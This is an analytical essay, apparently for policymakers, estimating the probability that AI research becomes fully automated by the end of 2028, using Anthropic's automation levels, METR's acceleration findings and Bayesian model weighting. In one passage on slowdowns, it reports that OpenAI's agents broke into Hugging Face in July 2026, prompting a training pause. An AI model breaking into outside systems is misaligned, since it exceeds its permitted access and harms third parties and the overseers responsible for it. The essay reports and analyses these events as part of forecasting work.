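Anthropic has published the most direct measurement of how much AI research is automated. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

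The odds of a piece of work being at AL4 therefore rose at least 35-fold in six months. Another rise of that size would bring the share of work at AL4 to about 92% by February 2027. But the adviser's claim would be false only if AI reached something like AL5, and the AL5 share is zero, so there is no trend to extend. Supervision may be the hardest part of a researcher's work to replace, even if it takes little time. Anthropic also made the ratings itself, from its own messages and documents.

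OpenAI's figures suggest the same gap. In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. At the start of the year, agents did about half a working day of work per researcher per day, and this has since grown to nearly six days, according to Inc. Russia's account of a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 30 November. But six days of agent work may contain much less than six days of useful research.

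AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Suppose AI did 90% of researchers' work instantly. The remaining 10% would take people as long as before, so research would go ten times as fast, but it would still need people and the adviser would still be right. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but says that people understand less about how much automation would speed up AI progress.

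Clark thinks the human part may be easier to replace than it looks. He says AI advances mostly because people take a system that works, make it larger, and fix what breaks, and that this takes few brilliant ideas. He points to an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI did less well at finishing the training of a small, partly trained model. By April 2026 the best systems scored 25–28% on this, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers.

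He also admits that AI had not yet had a radical new idea, and gives this as his reason for putting the chance by the end of 2027 at only 30%. His essay dates from May, and since then AI has helped settle an 87-year-old mathematical problem, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* That weakens the objection, but mathematicians can check a proof, whereas a researcher choosing between two expensive experiments often can't check the choice beforehand.

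In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported an outside test in which AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the agents were weakest at the deciding and analysing that the adviser's claim depends on.

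### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November the adviser could also have cited Anthropic. The company has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic, in its August risk report, did not believe its models had reached that threshold. Such judgements can be based on little evidence. Earlier in the year Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

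In an 11-week investigation, METR then found that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is the threshold itself. The adviser's evidence went out of date in about three months, even though it was a company's formal statement about its own work.

METR's estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the report had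 several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

METR also found that Anthropic's staff use AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who read the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The report is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but much weaker evidence that people will soon be unnecessary.

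### Forecasts built on METR's estimate

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how productive staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
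| Extend the growth in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because most of the methods share data from Anthropic. In the last one, Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Yet less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model.

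When something that improbable seems to have happened, either the model was wrong or the measurement was. Suppose METR would report a figure like this 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then believe in the speed-up with a probability of only

*(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%*

Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong. That is reasonable, since nobody had tested the model on anything like this. But they took the February 2027 date from the few runs of the same model that happened to fit. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary and say they published quickly because the subject was urgent.

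Other forecasters moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even if no one tried to slow AI down.

The best-known sceptical case is Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), published in September, six weeks before METR's report. It questioned whether self-improving AI will take off. Naam's estimate that AI at OpenAI reliably completes research tasks of only about 16 minutes is still a reason to doubt that it will soon work alone. A weak feedback loop, in which each improvement does little to speed up the next, is a poorer reason. It would make explosive progress unlikely after AI took over the research, but human researchers could still bring AI to that point through ordinary progress.

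### What each ground excludes

The long run without success comes closest to supporting the adviser. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives AGI a 0.54% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028. Automating AI research doesn't require AI that can do every other job, so its probability should be somewhat higher. The formula also ignores all evidence about how capable AI systems are. Even starting from 0.54%, the adviser can stay below 1% only if that evidence, taken together, is less than 1.9 times as probable if AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 as if it won't. The rise from under 1% to 26% at AL4 alone makes that hard to defend.

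Lead times rule out very little, because a company could probably start an automated project well into 2028 and still finish on time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The limits on computing power that Epoch AI studied would not stop progress before the end of 2028. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. The AI Security Institute lists possible bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results. It says it doesn't know when or how much AI will speed up.

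Multiplying the chances of automating each of the five phases doesn't work either, because AI would probably succeed or fail at them together. A model good enough to analyse ambiguous results would probably be good at designing experiments too. It is better to estimate the chance of automating the hardest phase, because full automation can't be more likely than that. For the adviser, the hardest phase is probably deciding what to work on, and nobody has shown that AI has less than a 1% chance of learning to do it in 25 months.

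The missing sign is AL5 work. Even if automation were coming in late 2028, we would not expect much AL5 work in August 2026, because AL4 work had barely existed six months earlier. The absence of AL5 work should lower the probability only slightly.

A deliberate slowdown could prove the adviser right even if the technology were ready, but the pauses of 2026 were too small for that. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed new security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for that kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving to other models. A company-wide or international pause would have a larger effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September.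 The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. There is no agreement on how such a slowdown would work.

None of these grounds gets the probability below 1% by itself, except for a base rate that ignores the last seventy years of results.

### Weighing one model against another

The adviser may have a detailed model of AI research that combines all these grounds and yields a 0.1% chance of the event. The government still has to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong and that people like Clark and Lifland are right.

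Their view implies a probability below Clark's 60% for the claim as written. Someone who holds it might put the chance that the technology could be ready by mid-2028 at 75%. If it is ready, there might be a 70% chance that no pause gets in the way, and if none does, a 75% chance that a company lets AI do everything. Multiplying these gives roughly 40%. All three figures are guesses, but the result is a fair summary of what the fast view implies.

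If the adviser grants that the fast view has a 10% chance of being right, the total is

*0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% = 0.09% + 4% = 4.1%*

Refining the 0.1% would hardly help, as with the formula of Ord and colleagues. Even if the probability from the adviser's model were zero, the total would still be 4.0%.

Write *w* for the weight on the fast view. The total is below 1% when

*(1 − w) × 0.1% + w × 40% < 1%*

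which means *w* < 0.9/39.9, or about 2.3%. The table shows how this limit changes with the fast view's figure.

| Fast view's probability | Total at 10% weight | Weight needed for a total below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | below 9.1% |
| 20% | 2.1% | below 4.5% |
| 40% | 4.1% | below 2.3% |
| 60% | 6.1% | below 1.5% |

The adviser could instead lower the fast view's 40% and leave its weight alone. At a weight of 10%, the 40% would have to fall below 9.1%. If the whole reduction came from expecting a pause, the chance that a pause prevents full automation by the deadline would have to rise from 30% to 84%, and no government has come close to ordering one.

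The answer therefore depends on how much weight the adviser gives the fast view. To rule the event out, the adviser has to be more than 97.7% sure that this view is wrong, and that much confidence is hard to justify. Lifland and colleagues had worked on this question for longer than almost anyone, and still had to abandon their model's forecast within three months. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, both forecasts were too cautious. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that extreme scenarios may be hard to rule out in advance.

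The weight on the fast view should also change with the evidence. Suppose a report like METR's is twice as probable if the fast view is right. A weight of 10% then becomes 18%, and the total probability of the event rises to 7.4%. For an adviser who started with a weight of 2% and had narrowly ruled the event out, at 0.9%, the weight would rise to 3.9% and the total to 1.7%. An exclusion like this is not secure enough to plan around, because one ambiguous report can overturn it. A result like that of Kirgis and colleagues might be half as probable on the fast view, which would cancel the change.

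On this evidence, the adviser's exclusion is assumption-based. Fully automated research by the end of 2028 may still be unlikely. The total probability is 10% at a weight of 25% and 20% at a weight of 50%, so the adviser would probably be right in either case.

### What more forecasters would add

The government could ask ten advisers instead of one. Suppose nine say 0.1% and the tenth says 40%. The average is 4.1%, the same as before, but the fast view's weight now depends on how many advisers hold it. No single adviser has chosen that weight, which is useful if the government picked the ten for their knowledge and not for their opinions.

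How the government combines the ten answers matters as much as whom it asks. Their median is 0.1%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root, which gives 0.19%. With a threshold of 1%, the government would rule the event out if it used either of these methods, but not if it used the average.

The median and the geometric mean make sense if all ten advisers use much the same model and differ because of small errors of judgement. Here, though, they disagree about which model is right. If the tenth adviser's model has a one in ten chance of being correct, the event has at least a 4% chance, however confident the other nine are. So the government should use the average.

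Ten answers also might not be independent of each other. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the largest single influence on their new forecasts. Christiano, who criticised the ten-step estimate, now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thezvi discusses his predictions among the reactions to the same report. By 19 November the press was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). If METR misread Anthropic's data, many of these people could be wrong for the same reason. The AI Security Institute's letter adds little independent support, because it relies heavily on the companies' own figures.

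Aggregating forecasts also can't recover information that none of the forecasters has, and most of them haven't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Findings that would change the answer

Starting from a probability of 4.1%, the government can rule the event out only if it sees evidence that is about 4.2 times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. Some observations could provide that evidence well before the end of 2028.

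The most useful sign to watch for is the first AL5 work. Suppose outsiders have confirmed that no company has any by June 2028. The chance of seeing this might be 15% if automation were going to arrive by December, since AI could still improve very quickly in the last six months, and 97% if it weren't. The probability of arrival would then fall from 4.1% to about 0.7%, and the exclusion would rest on something people had observed. The probability would also fall if the share of AL4 work stopped rising in 2027, if a second METR investigation found that progress had returned to its old speed, or if there were an international pause and inspectors could confirm that companies were keeping to it.

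AL5 work in even one important area by the end of 2027 would count heavily against the adviser. If the chance of that is 80% when full automation is coming by the end of 2028 and 20% when it isn't, seeing it would raise an estimate of 4.1% to 15%, and an adviser's estimate of 0.9% to 3.5%. It would also be strong evidence if outside researchers accepted results from studies that AI had chosen, run and interpreted by itself, because that is where the agents failed in July 2026. An announcement by OpenAI in March 2028 that it had met its target would be weaker evidence unless it also published how often people still had to step in.

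Clark thinks that if automated AI research hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the present approach to AI. That goes too far, because he himself forecasts a 40% chance that it won't happen by then, and a pause or a shortage of computers could be the cause. Missing the date would still be a reason to lower the probability for 2029 and 2030.

The government can see these findings only if companies report them. CSET says that what outsiders know about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. OpenAI says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly, and the AI Security Institute is drafting voluntary standards for reporting it. With good access, the government could eventually base its judgment on the minimum time a project would take. If training and checking a new model takes at least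 three months, an automated project that hasn't begun by 1 October 2028 can't finish by 31 December. Inspectors could then rule the event out if they found no such project under way at any company on 1 October.
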